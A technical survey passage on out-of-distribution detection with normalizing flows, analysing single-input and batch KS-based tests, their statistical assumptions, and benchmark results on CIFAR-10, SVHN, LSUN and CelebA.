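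When the two statistics were tested separately, Anderson–Darling was better at detecting changes of brightness, and the spectrum ratio was better at detecting motion blur and pixelation. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, combining them by DoSE's method, which estimates the density of each statistic and adds up the logarithms, instead of taking the maximum lowered the AUROC from 0.946 to 0.915. DoSE's method treats an unusually low Anderson–Darling statistic as suspicious, but a low value indicates a good fit and is no reason to flag an image.

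In the test with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the 150 images with the lowest likelihoods all came from CIFAR-10, so a likelihood detector would first flag 150 normal images. Most of the 150 images with the highest SITN scores were house numbers from SVHN. SITN's scores also had little relation to how compressible an image was, while the likelihood, typicality and DoSE scores all depended strongly on it.

### Flat backgrounds

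SITN raises false alarms on some images with large areas of a single colour. Bomatter and colleagues found many such images among those with the highest Anderson–Darling statistics, some from SVHN and others from CIFAR-10. The flat areas were still visible in the codes. The high statistics correctly indicated that the codes were not Gaussian, but this was because the flow had failed to turn flat backgrounds into noise, even for images of the kind it was trained on.

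They suspect the network's U-Net architecture. Diffusion models, which are related, have a similar problem. *There and Back Again* (2024) ran their generation process backwards to recover the noise behind an image. The recovered codes departed from a Gaussian mostly in the smooth areas, where the noise was less varied, and the paper traces this mainly to the first steps of the backward run.

In *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion*, Bourriez, Vérine and Genovesio (2026) found that the codes of images with little fine detail, such as sketches and low-resolution microscope images, kept a coarse imprint of the image. The imprint was stronger at lower resolutions. It disappeared when they trained the network to predict the clean image instead of the noise, so the training target can matter as well as the architecture. The networks in SITN's experiments predict the difference between image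 and noise, and it is unclear whether another target would help.

Calibration does not remove this problem, because its guarantee limits the false-alarm rate over all in-distribution images together, not for each kind of image. If 4% of in-distribution images have flat backgrounds, a detector with a 5% target could flag every one of them and still meet the guarantee. A hospital or factory whose images often have flat backgrounds needs to check the false-alarm rate on those images separately.

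### Checking whether the flow fits

A threshold set on held-out data keeps false alarms at the intended rate even if the flow is poor. Bomatter and colleagues present this as a strength, and note that a poor flow leads to more missed detections. But a bad fit therefore doesn't show up in the false-alarm rate, so the flow has to be tested separately.

In another single-input test from 2026, *Making Generative Models Know What They Don't Know via Hypothesis Testing*, Kurscheidt and Vergari compute a goodness-of-fit statistic from an input's latent code and convert it to a p-value. If the flow fits perfectly, the p-values of held-out normal images are uniform between 0 and 1, so testing them for uniformity tests the flow. For example, about 50 of 1,000 such images should have p-values below 0.05. If 300 do, the KS distance from the uniform distribution is at least 0.25, well above the 5% critical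 value of 0.043 for 1,000 values, so their codes clearly don't follow the prior.

Kurscheidt and Vergari then recalibrate the statistic for use on single inputs. For example, if 20% of held-out images have a p-value of 0.01 or less, an input with a p-value of 0.01 is not very unusual, and its recalibrated p-value is 0.2. With a single statistic, this correction changes the threshold but not the ranking of the inputs, so the AUROC stays the same. The correction cannot help separate normal from out-of-distribution images if the flow gives both equally unusual codes, so they recommend using the recalibrated p-values as scores only when the flow fits well enough.

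A flow cannot be required to pass a uniformity test of unlimited power to count as fitted well enough. *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* illustrates this with a model of exactly the right form, a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation are fitted to draws from N(0, 1). The fitted mean is slightly wrong because the training sample is finite. A test of the mean has about an even chance of detecting a typical error once the test sample is about four times as large as the training sample. For a detector, the size of the deviation from uniformity is more useful than the fact that a test with a large enough sample rejects the flow.

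In industrial inspection, a flow can fit badly and still detect defects. *AltUB* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2022) studies flows that learn the features of defect-free products and find defects from the density of the latent code. It uses the KS statistic to check the flow, not to score products. One coordinate should have followed N(0, 1) across normal images but was centred near 2 with a smaller spread, so its KS distance from N(0, 1) is about 0.8.

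To fix this, they let training adjust the mean and variance of the prior, with occasional larger steps to bring the prior closer to the distribution of the codes. Across four feature extractors, the average KS distance per channel of the code fell from 0.074–0.091 to 0.037–0.057. On MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 images of industrial objects and textures, the average AUROC for locating defects rose only from 0.982 to 0.984, but the results varied less during training, and their standard deviation fell from 0.0033 to 0.0013. Lower variation is valuable when there are no defective examples to help choose when to stop training.

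A test on a single code can miss offsets in individual coordinates. Suppose half the coordinates follow N(0.6, 0.8²) and the other half N(−0.6, 0.8²), in no particular order. The pooled coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, and their distribution is about 0.009 from N(0, 1) in KS distance, well below the critical value of 0.025 for 3,072 coordinates. Testing one coordinate across 100 images would easily reveal its offset, because the KS distance for each coordinate is about 0.27 and the critical value for 100 observations is 0.136.

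## What the tests assume

Jiang et al. and Zhang et al. tested batches of independent images, and their out-of-distribution batches contained no in-distribution images. The held-out images came from the same collection as the training images. A detector in use may face data that doesn't meet these conditions. The table lists six assumptions behind the tests.

| Assumption | Tests that rely on it |
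|---|---|
| Foreign data lie farther from the reference than in-distribution data | All, each with its own reference |
| Random projections keep the difference | GOD1KS and GOD2KS |
| All inputs in a batch share a source | All batch tests |
| Inputs are independent of one another | All batch tests, and SITN when setting its threshold |
| The reference data cover all legitimate variation | All |
| Settings can be chosen without foreign data | All |

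### Are foreign codes farther from the prior?

GOD1KS, KLOD and SITN compare latent codes with the Gaussian prior, so they need foreign codes to fit the prior worse than in-distribution codes do. Zhang and colleagues argue for this in three steps:

1. The foreign and training images come from very different distributions. No CIFAR-10 image is also a house number from SVHN, so the divergence between the two distributions can be assumed to be very large.
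2. A smooth invertible map preserves the KL divergence and a family of related measures, so the foreign codes are equally far from the training codes.
3. Maximum-likelihood training brings the training codes close to the prior, so the foreign codes must be far from the prior too.

The last step needs the triangle inequality, which holds for any proper distance. Total variation, one example from the family, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the foreign codes are 0.99 from the training codes, and the training codes are 0.05 from the prior, the foreign codes are at least 0.94 from the prior.

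However, 0.05 is a very demanding requirement in thousands of dimensions. Suppose a flow is perfect except that the training codes have a standard deviation of 1.05 in each of 3,072 coordinates, instead of the prior's 1. The total variation between the training codes and the prior is then about 0.94, because a code's length is almost enough to identify which distribution it came from. In that case, the inequality guarantees only that the foreign codes are at least 0.05 from the prior.

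Flows are trained to reduce the KL divergence, for which the inequality can fail completely. Suppose the training codes follow the prior except that they never fall in one region with a prior probability of 1%. Their KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. If the foreign codes follow the prior exactly, their divergence from the prior is zero, but their divergence from the training codes is infinite, because 1% of them fall where training codes never do.

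For Gaussians, a weaker inequality rules this out. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, consider three Gaussians, with a small divergence ε₁ from the first to the second and ε₂ from the second to the third. The divergence from the first to the third is then at most about

3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂)

If ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.01, the bound is 0.08. But each is a divergence for the whole code, which has 3,072 coordinates, so a total of 0.01 allows an error of only about 0.2% in each standard deviation. A flow whose average log-likelihood is 0.01 bits per pixel value below the best possible has a divergence of 21 nats.

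Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the Glow they used for CIFAR-10 could not generate meaningful images, so its codes were not close enough to the prior for their analysis to apply. Yet with the same flow, KLODS separated batches of ten SVHN images from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.998. KLOD also worked on variational autoencoders, which the theorem doesn't cover because they are not invertible. These results are good evidence about the datasets tested, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them. GOD1KS failed on Glow, which shows that the codes of out-of-distribution data can also lie closer to the prior than those of in-distribution data.

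### KS distances on projections can change

GOD2KS does not need the third step, because it uses the training codes as its reference. The second step does not apply to it, because a flow does not necessarily preserve KS distances on projections. Jiang and colleagues give the KS distance as an example of a preserved measure only for single numbers under a monotone map.

The two Gaussians in the plane with correlations of +0.5 and −0.5 both follow N(0, 1) when projected on the horizontal axis, so the KS distance between them along that axis is zero. After the perfect flow that rescales the two diagonals, the training codes have variance 1 along that axis and the foreign codes have variance 1.67, so the distance rises to 0.06. Along some other directions, the flow reduces the distance.

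A flow can also hide almost the entire difference between the foreign codes and the prior from the KS test. Suppose the prior is a standard Gaussian in the plane, and the foreign codes follow the same Gaussian restricted to the right half. Their projections on the horizontal axis are all positive, so the KS distance from N(0, 1) is 0.5. Suppose the flow then gets a final layer that rotates every code around the origin by an angle that grows quickly with its distance from the origin. This rotation is smooth and invertible, and it leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged, so the flow fits the training data exactly as well as before. But it winds the half-plane into a fine spiral that covers all directions almost evenly, so the KS distance falls almost to zero in every direction. The rotation doesn't change the KL divergence of the foreign codes from the prior, which stays at ln 2, or 0.69.

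Any advantage of latent codes over pixels therefore depends on how the flow happens to arrange the difference, and theory does not promise one.

SITN makes the stronger assumption that individual foreign codes look unlike noise. Bomatter and colleagues reason that a flow conserves probability, so images that are very improbable under the training distribution must have codes in a region that is very improbable under the prior. This is correct for a perfect flow, but codes in an improbable region can still look like noise. For example, a million tiny balls, each centred on a randomly drawn noise vector, have negligible total probability, yet nearly all the codes in them would pass both of SITN's tests.

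DiffPath, a rival detector by Heng and colleagues, makes the opposite assumption. According to Bomatter and colleagues, it relies on diffusion models mapping even out-of-distribution images approximately to Gaussian noise. Bomatter and colleagues expect a deterministic, invertible flow to behave differently. Their experiments support this for images of house numbers, but invertibility alone does not ensure it.

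### Most projections look Gaussian

A random projection almost surely keeps some difference between two distributions, but the difference may be tiny. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, whatever the shape of the data. This suggests that in high dimensions the difference is usually tiny unless the means or variances differ.

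The result applies when most of the vectors have nearly the same length and most pairs are nearly perpendicular. The projection of a vector of length 55.4 in 3,072 dimensions on a random direction behaves like a draw from N(0, 1), because the squared length divided by the number of dimensions is about 1. A second vector perpendicular to the first gives a nearly independent draw. The projections of a large collection of such vectors therefore look like a sample from a Gaussian, even if the vectors have a very different distribution.

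The original theorem describes a limit. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions for a fixed number of points and dimensions. If the lengths vary, most projections look like a mixture of Gaussians with different variances (Duembgen, *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings*, 2024).

None of these papers discusses GOD1KS or GOD2KS, and Jiang and colleagues do not mention the result. But if the result holds for latent codes, the two tests mainly compare means and variances, because one-dimensional Gaussians can differ only in these. This is an inference, and two calculations show how strong the effect could be.

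In the first case, each coordinate of the foreign codes is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability, so their mean and covariance match the prior's. Projected onto a coordinate axis, the codes have a KS distance of 0.341 from N(0, 1), which a test can detect with about 16 codes. Projected onto a typical random direction in 3,072 dimensions, they have a distance of about 0.00005, and a test would need nearly a billion codes to detect it.

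The second concerns correlations. Suppose the foreign codes are Gaussian and their coordinates come in pairs with a correlation of 0.8. In two dimensions, the KS distance from N(0, 1) averages about 0.07 over all directions. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction mixes all 1,536 pairs, and their effects largely cancel. The variance along it is 1, give or take 0.02, so the KS distance is typically about 0.002, and a single test would need about 300,000 codes to detect the difference. The two-dimensional picture that Jiang and colleagues use to explain their method makes correlations look much easier to detect than they are in images.

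The experiments fit this inference. Jiang and colleagues found that LSUN's scenes, whose pixels have nearly the same means and variances as CIFAR-10's, were much harder to detect than SVHN's house numbers, whose pixel variances differ from CIFAR-10's. The evidence is indirect because they measured the pixels and not the codes. They did not compare GOD2KS with a test of only the mean and variance of each projection, which would be a direct check.

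The result may not hold when a few directions account for much of the variation, as overall brightness does in pixel data. Many pairs of vectors are then far from perpendicular, and their projections can have other shapes.

Searching for unusual directions, as Duembgen does, does not work with a small batch. For example, ten ordinary codes are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each projects to about 17.5 on the direction of their sum, while a draw from N(0, 1) almost never goes beyond 4. The KS distance along that direction is practically 1, even though the batch is ordinary.

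### Batches that mix normal and foreign inputs

If only a few of the inputs in a batch are foreign, the KS distance has a strict limit. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the reference, G that of the foreign inputs and e the share of foreign inputs. The mixed data have the distribution function

H = (1 − e)F + eG

and so

H − F = e(G − F)

F and G both lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1 at any point, and H therefore differs from F by at most e. Likewise, replacing k of the n observations in a sample changes its empirical distribution function by at most k/n at any point.

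If a fraction e of the inputs is foreign and the rest follow the reference distribution, the KS distance between the mixture and the reference is eD, where D is the distance for the foreign inputs alone. Since D is at most 1, 10% foreign inputs give a distance of at most 0.1. The 5% critical value for n inputs, 1.36/√n, equals eD when n = (1.36/(eD))², which is about 185 for a distance of 0.1.

| Share of foreign inputs | Inputs needed if D = 1 | Inputs needed if D = 0.4 |
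|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 46 |
| 20% | 46 | 290 |
| 10% | 185 | 1,160 |
| 5% | 740 | 4,600 |
| 1% | 18,500 | 116,000 |

D = 1 means that the foreign values do not overlap with the reference values. A KS test is then a poor choice, because a rule that flags any value outside the normal range would work with only one foreign input.

The limit of e also applies to the scores of GOD1KS and GOD2KS, because an average of distances cannot change by more than the largest change in any of them. But their thresholds can be lower than 1.36/√n, because the average over 50 directions varies much less than a single distance. One foreign image in a batch of ten could then be detected, but only if its projections are extreme in most directions. If its code has an ordinary length and is perpendicular to the others, the score hardly changes.

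This insensitivity also has an advantage, because one corrupted file has little influence on a KS distance. The typicality test uses the batch's average negative log-likelihood, which a single image can shift by any amount. If one image in a batch of ten is 20,000 nats above normal, it raises the average by 2,000 nats, which may be enough for an alarm. The alarm is useful if the image is the start of an attack, but it is a nuisance if the cause is a single transmission error.

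Zhang and colleagues' mixed batches contained only foreign images, so their tests do not show whether KLODS can find a few foreign images among normal ones. When foreign inputs arrive singly in a stream, a single-input test such as SITN is the better choice, and it also identifies the foreign input.

### Video frames and other dependent inputs

The critical values of a KS test assume independent observations, and successive video frames are far from independent. Suppose a batch contains ten nearly identical frames of an ordinary scene. In each direction, their projections all fall at about the same value v, so their empirical CDF jumps from 0 to 1 there. The KS distance from N(0, 1) is then the larger of the normal CDF at v and one minus that value. This distance is never below 0.5 and averages 0.75, compared with 0.26 for ten independent images. GOD1KS and GOD2KS would both flag practically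 every such clip.

Larger batches do not help if they only add more copies. Ten nearly identical frames from each of ten scenes carry about as much information as ten images. The critical value for 100 observations is 0.136, but the distance exceeds this in about 99% of independent samples of ten.

The typicality test has a milder version of this problem. Suppose the log-likelihoods of single images follow a Gaussian, and the threshold for batches of ten gives 1% false alarms. This threshold is set for ten independent images, whose average log-likelihood has a standard deviation √10 times smaller than that of a single image. If the ten images are copies of one image, their average varies as much as a single image's log-likelihood, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 42%.

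An operator can restore the intended false-alarm rate by setting the threshold on held-out batches collected the same way, such as ten successive frames from ordinary videos. However, this threshold allows large distances, so the test loses most of its sensitivity. Taking frames far apart in time is better, though it delays the result.

Dependence can also come from how people sort their data. A warehouse might photograph ten trainers in a row, then ten shirts. When Jiang and colleagues trained a RealNVP on one class of FashionMNIST and tested batches of ten from the other nine, GOD2KS had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for every class. The classes clearly have different distributions, so a flow trained on all ten might well flag a batch of only trainers.

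SITN scores each input separately, so copies do not distort the score. But its threshold comes from held-out images, and its guarantee holds only if those images are independent. The margin is 0.027 for 2,500 independent images, but it grows to about 0.27 if the images are frames from 25 recordings and barely change within each recording. False alarms on video also tend to come in runs, for example while a camera points at a blank wall.

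### Legitimate variation missing from the reference

A two-sample test checks whether two distributions differ, not whether the difference matters. If a hospital replaces a scanner, the new scans are out-of-distribution by definition, even if the downstream model performs well on them. A larger batch makes the test more likely to flag them.

False alarms can occur even if the reference includes every source. Suppose a detector's training data come equally from two hospitals, and along some direction the codes follow N(−0.5, 1) for the first hospital and N(0.5, 1) for the second. The second hospital's distribution is then a KS distance of 0.19 from the pooled reference, half the distance between the two hospitals. A KS test at the 5% level would have at least an even chance of rejecting a batch of about 50 ordinary scans from that hospital. Thresholds set on random batches from the pooled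 data would not reveal the problem, because those batches contain scans from both hospitals. Each held-out batch should come from one hospital, as batches will in use.

The published experiments avoid this difficulty by splitting their data at random. Jiang and colleagues held out a random tenth of the training images for validation, and Bomatter and colleagues did the same for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. SITN's false-alarm guarantee therefore covers new images from the same collection, but not images from a newer camera. A stricter experiment would hold out all the images from one hospital, device or year and count how often the detector flags them.

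A flow often fits its training images slightly better than new ones, so GOD2KS may also score normal batches too high when it compares them with training codes. Held-out images are a safer reference, and using them need not reduce accuracy much. When Bomatter and colleagues fitted SITN's quantiles on validation images rather than training images, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.948 to 0.946.

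### Choosing settings without foreign data

A detector's designer must choose how long to train the flow and how many projections to use. If the designer makes these choices using out-of-distribution data, the results may be better than a user without such data could achieve.

Jiang and colleagues report using a validation set to select "the training epoch that optimizes our GOD2KS performance". The number of epochs they chose varies widely.

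| Training set | RealNVP epochs | Glow epochs |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 50 | 200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 5 |
| SVHN | 100 | 200 |
| CelebA | 50 | 200 |

The instructions published with the code *Out-of-distribution detection with flow generative models* give a training batch size of 64 for Glow. At that size, two epochs on CIFAR-10 update the network only about 1,400 times, compared with over 200,000 times for the training on SVHN. Someone judging the flow by its likelihood or its generated images would be unlikely to stop training on CIFAR-10 so early.

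Measuring detection performance by AUROC requires foreign images as well as in-distribution ones. The paper does not name the foreign datasets used to select the number of training epochs. It describes a validation set made from a tenth of each dataset's training images, so the foreign images were probably validation images from the other datasets. If so, they were different images from those in the final test, but of the same kinds. LSUN may be an exception, because the experiments used only its test images. The paper also leaves unclear how many training lengths were compared and how the foreign datasets were weighed against one another. The published instructions list the final numbers of epochs but no command for selecting them.

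They chose the number of projections in a similar way. They settled on 50 for RealNVP by measuring detection on FashionMNIST against MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN, two pairs that also appear in the main results. They then repeated the selection for Glow.

It is hard to say how much this inflated the results. Each flow had one training length for all of its foreign datasets, which limits how closely the choice could fit any one of them, and the benefit of extra projections levels off. But training length clearly matters, as shown by the larger Glow's decline on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The selection also favours GOD2KS over its rivals, since Jiang and colleagues report that GOD1KS, KLOD and the typicality test are more sensitive to training time. Some of the rivals' failures on Glow might disappear with a different training length.

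A fairer procedure would choose the settings using some foreign datasets and report results only on others. For example, the designer could choose the training length using SVHN and LSUN, then test on CelebA. This would show whether the settings carry over to foreign data the designer did not anticipate.

Bomatter and colleagues trained each flow for 500,000 updates and kept the version with the lowest loss on in-distribution validation images. This rule needs no out-of-distribution data, but it may not pick the best detector, because a flow that fits the training data better can be worse at separating out-of-distribution data. To analyse missed detections, they had to assume a form for the out-of-distribution data. They chose a simple one in which the latent codes are Gaussian with mean zero and differ from the prior only in variance.

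## Inputs close to the training distribution

An out-of-distribution (OOD) image can resemble the training data in its pixel statistics, such as means, variances and local patterns, or in its content. LSUN's images of bedrooms and kitchens have almost the same pixel means and variances as CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, but different content. Lowering the contrast of a CIFAR-10 photograph changes its statistics but keeps its content. CIFAR-100 is close to CIFAR-10 in both statistics and content, while SVHN differs from it in both.

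For a flow trained on pixels, the statistics of an image matter much more than its content. Kirichenko and colleagues used a RealNVP trained on CelebA's faces to compute the latent codes of faces, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. In each code, they replaced the coordinates for a 10 × 10 square in the middle of the image with Gaussian noise, then ran the flow backwards. The rest of the image came back almost unchanged, and the flow drew part of a face in the square, whatever the surrounding picture showed. The code therefore stores an image patch by patch, and nothing in it directly records whether the whole image shows a face or a house number. As a result, a dataset whose content looks plainly foreign to people can still be close to the training distribution for a flow.

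### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

Jiang and colleagues trained flows on CIFAR-10 and tested them on batches from CIFAR-100. They give no figures, but describe the results as similar to those of the older batch tests, which did about as well as random guessing. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, the typicality test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, even with 150 images per batch.

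If the log-likelihoods of the two datasets have the same spread, a 20% detection rate at the 1% level implies that their averages differ by only about 0.14 standard deviations. A 50% chance of detection would then require about 330 images, and a 90% chance about 740. For single images, a shift of this size gives an AUROC of about 0.54.

Other generative models do little better on single images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) lists 15 results for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, 13 of them between 0.50 and 0.62. The exceptions are 0.736 for the complexity correction on Glow and 0.830 for an energy-based model, which learns a density without requiring it to integrate to one. The complexity correction fell to 0.519 on a diffusion model, so its success on Glow does not seem to carry over.

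Several of these methods do very well on easier data but much worse on inputs close to the training distribution. DoSE has an AUROC of 0.955 against SVHN and 0.571 against CIFAR-100. A diffusion method that masks parts of an image and redraws them has 0.992 and 0.604 on the same two datasets. Heng and colleagues remark that near-distribution tasks are not a standard part of evaluating generative methods, so the published results are mostly on the easier pairs.

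The two CIFAR datasets are also nearly interchangeable in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues. With RealNVP and batches of ten, GOD2KS scored 0.98 against SVHN whether the flow was trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. With a flow trained on CelebA, it scored 0.99 against both CIFAR datasets. Given these similar results, the test's inability to separate the two datasets from each other is unsurprising.

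### Faces and photographs with the same likelihoods

When a Glow model is trained on CelebA, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images peak at nearly the same value as those of CelebA's faces. Nalisnick and colleagues computed the typicality test's distance for each complete test set and found that it was smaller for the CIFAR images than for the faces. Any threshold low enough to reject the CIFAR images would therefore also reject the faces.

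Jiang and colleagues tested the same pairs with their own, smaller Glow. The table gives the AUROC for flows trained on CelebA.

| Tested on | Batch size | Typicality | GOD2KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| LSUN | 5 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| LSUN | 20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The datasets have similar likelihoods, but their latent codes differ enough for GOD2KS to separate them almost perfectly with 20 images. This similarity also depends on the flow, since the typicality test had an AUROC of 0.98 on CelebA against CIFAR-10 with a RealNVP and batches of five. Nalisnick and colleagues also saw less overlap in likelihood with PixelCNN and with a variational autoencoder.

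This problem is milder than the one CIFAR-100 poses, because changing the score or the model solves it. It can still mislead anyone who relies on the typicality test, because they cannot tell from in-distribution data that a particular out-of-distribution dataset has matching likelihoods.

### CIFAR-10 against LSUN

LSUN is the most instructive case because people can easily tell its indoor and outdoor scenes from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. The table gives AUROCs from Jiang and colleagues for flows trained on CIFAR-10. They used batches of 100 only for the two KS tests with RealNVP.

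| Flow | Batch size | Typicality | KLOD (squared mean) | GOD1KS | GOD2KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP | 5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| RealNVP | 10 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| RealNVP | 20 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| RealNVP | 100 | – | – | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Glow | 5 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Glow | 10 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Glow | 20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

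Jiang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the close match in pixel means and variances. This fits with the fact that random projections tend to look Gaussian, which leaves the KS tests little to compare besides means and variances.

A larger batch helps only if the out-of-distribution data are further from the reference than the training data are. With RealNVP, LSUN's codes are evidently a little further from the reference than CIFAR-10's, so both KS tests improve with batch size. With Glow, LSUN's codes are closer to the prior than CIFAR-10's, so GOD1KS ranks the batches backwards, and it does so more consistently with 20 images than with five.

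GOD2KS should avoid this problem because it compares each batch with CIFAR-10's own codes. The codes of the two datasets must also differ, since identical codes would give GOD1KS an AUROC of 0.5 at every batch size. GOD2KS should therefore work on Glow too, given enough images. However, its AUROC does not improve as batches grow to 20 images. It falls from 0.60 to 0.55, though this is probably not a real trend, because an AUROC based on 500 batches from each dataset can easily vary by 0.02 or more by chance. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.63.

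Comparing codes with the prior can reveal a difference that comparing them with CIFAR-10's codes misses, but it can wrongly make LSUN look like the better match. Suppose that CIFAR-10's codes have a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction and LSUN's have 0.55. Their KS distances from the prior are then 0.16 and 0.14, while the distance between the two sets of codes is only 0.023. In a batch of 20, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.19. A true distance of 0.023 hardly raises this average, and a single KS test would need about 3,500 codes to detect it reliably. Distances of 0.16 and 0.14 raise the average noticeably and by different amounts, which can be told apart after averaging over 200 directions.

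These standard deviations are a guess, because the paper does not report the spread of the codes. They would also explain why the squared mean, which grows with that spread, stays above 0.5 on Glow.

The typicality test does best on Glow, reaching 0.99 with 20 images. Unlike either KS test, it uses the volume term of the likelihood. On RealNVP, the squared mean is the best of the four at all three sizes where they can be compared. LSUN is thus close to CIFAR-10 for some combinations of flow and score and fairly far for others.

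Jiang and colleagues propose larger batches as the immediate solution. With RealNVP trained on CIFAR-100, batches of 100 images raised the AUROC against LSUN to 0.90 for GOD1KS and 0.99 for GOD2KS. With batches of more than 200, detection was perfect when the model was trained on either CIFAR dataset. Batches of this size are reasonable for an instrument that produces thousands of images a day. But they report the improvement only for RealNVP, and their tests need it most with Glow.

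### One class against the other nine

A stricter test of whether a method detects differences in content takes the in-distribution and out-of-distribution images from the same dataset, so that the camera, image size and processing are the same for both. Jiang and colleagues trained a RealNVP on one class at a time and treated the other nine as out-of-distribution. The table gives the AUROC for batches of ten images from CIFAR-10.

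| Training class | Typicality | KLOD (squared mean) | GOD2KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Automobile | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Bird | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Cat | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Deer | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Dog | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Frog | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Horse | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Ship | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Truck | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The three hardest classes for GOD2KS are automobiles, cats and horses, where it scores 0.63 to 0.68, and GOD1KS scores almost the same. The easiest are ships and aeroplanes, which usually appear against sea or sky, so the tests may be detecting large blue or grey areas more than the objects themselves. If so, they might not flag a batch of seascapes without ships.

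FashionMNIST's classes are much easier, with both KS tests scoring 0.95 or more. Each picture shows one centred garment on a black background, so the garment's shape largely determines which pixels are bright, and a change of class changes the pixel means. In CIFAR-10, the object's position, colour and background vary within each class, so a change of class affects the statistics less. The FashionMNIST results are therefore weak evidence of how the tests perform on natural photographs.

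Some non-image data fall between these extremes. Kirichenko and colleagues used two particle-physics datasets, with 15 and 50 measurements per event, each divided into signal and background classes. They trained a flow on each class and tested it on the other. Single-event likelihood gave an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.88, and the training class generally received higher likelihoods in all four cases. They attribute this to the measurements being higher-level than pixels.

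### Weak cases for the single-input test

The hardest pair of datasets for SITN was CIFAR-10 against CelebA, but its AUROC of 0.671 was still well above those of DoSE (0.432) and typicality (0.421). Bomatter and colleagues explain that the likelihoods of the two datasets overlap and that CelebA's are more concentrated, so a typical CelebA face gets a more normal score under DoSE and typicality than a typical CIFAR-10 image does.

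SITN did much better in the opposite direction, scoring 0.910, perhaps because CIFAR-10 is more varied. A flow that has learned to turn frogs, ships and trucks into noise may also turn a face into noise, while a flow trained only on faces has not been trained to do this with trucks.

Changes of contrast and fog are near in the other sense, because the content stays the same. They gave SITN its two lowest scores on damaged images, 0.60 and 0.64. Typicality and DoSE did better on contrast, scoring 0.69 and 0.70. If the flow turns lower contrast into a change of scale in the code, only SITN's Anderson–Darling statistic can detect it. The scores average over mild and severe changes, so they may hide good detection of the severe ones.

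Bomatter and colleagues did not include CIFAR-100 in their main comparison, so it is unknown whether testing the coordinates of a single code helps when inputs resemble the training data in both content and statistics.

### How resizing can fake success

A detector can appear to separate two similar datasets when it is detecting differences in how the files were prepared. Heng and colleagues found this in their own method, DiffPath, which uses the same diffusion model for every training set. It follows an image's path to noise in about ten steps and summarises the path's direction and curvature in six numbers. A simple density model, fitted to these numbers for the training images, then scores new images.

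Their ImageNet model accepts only 64 × 64 images, so they had to enlarge CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images, which blurred them, and shrink CelebA's larger images, which did not. With the images resized this way, DiffPath separated the two datasets almost perfectly. For a fair comparison, they then shrank CelebA to 32 × 32 before enlarging both datasets to 64 × 64, so that both were equally blurred. The table gives the AUROC before and after this correction.

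| In-distribution, foreign | Unequal resizing | Equal resizing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10, Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.580 | 0.580 |

The scores for the last two pairs do not change because all their images start at 32 × 32. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the blur accounted for the entire result. However, a version of DiffPath trained on CelebA works at 32 × 32, needs no enlargement and reached 0.897 on this pair.

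Jiang and colleagues avoided this error by shrinking LSUN and CelebA images to 32 × 32. Shrinking can leave its own traces, such as jagged edges when the software skips pixels instead of averaging them. A simple check is to process some in-distribution images the same way as the out-of-distribution ones, where the image sizes allow it, and see whether the detector flags them. If it does, part of its apparent success comes from the processing.

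### Flows on features from a pretrained network

If pixels carry too little information about content, a flow can instead learn the distribution of features from a network trained to recognise objects. Kirichenko and colleagues used an EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, to turn each image into 1,792 features, and trained a RealNVP flow on these features. The table compares the AUROC of the likelihood for pixels and for features.

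| Trained on, tested on | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |

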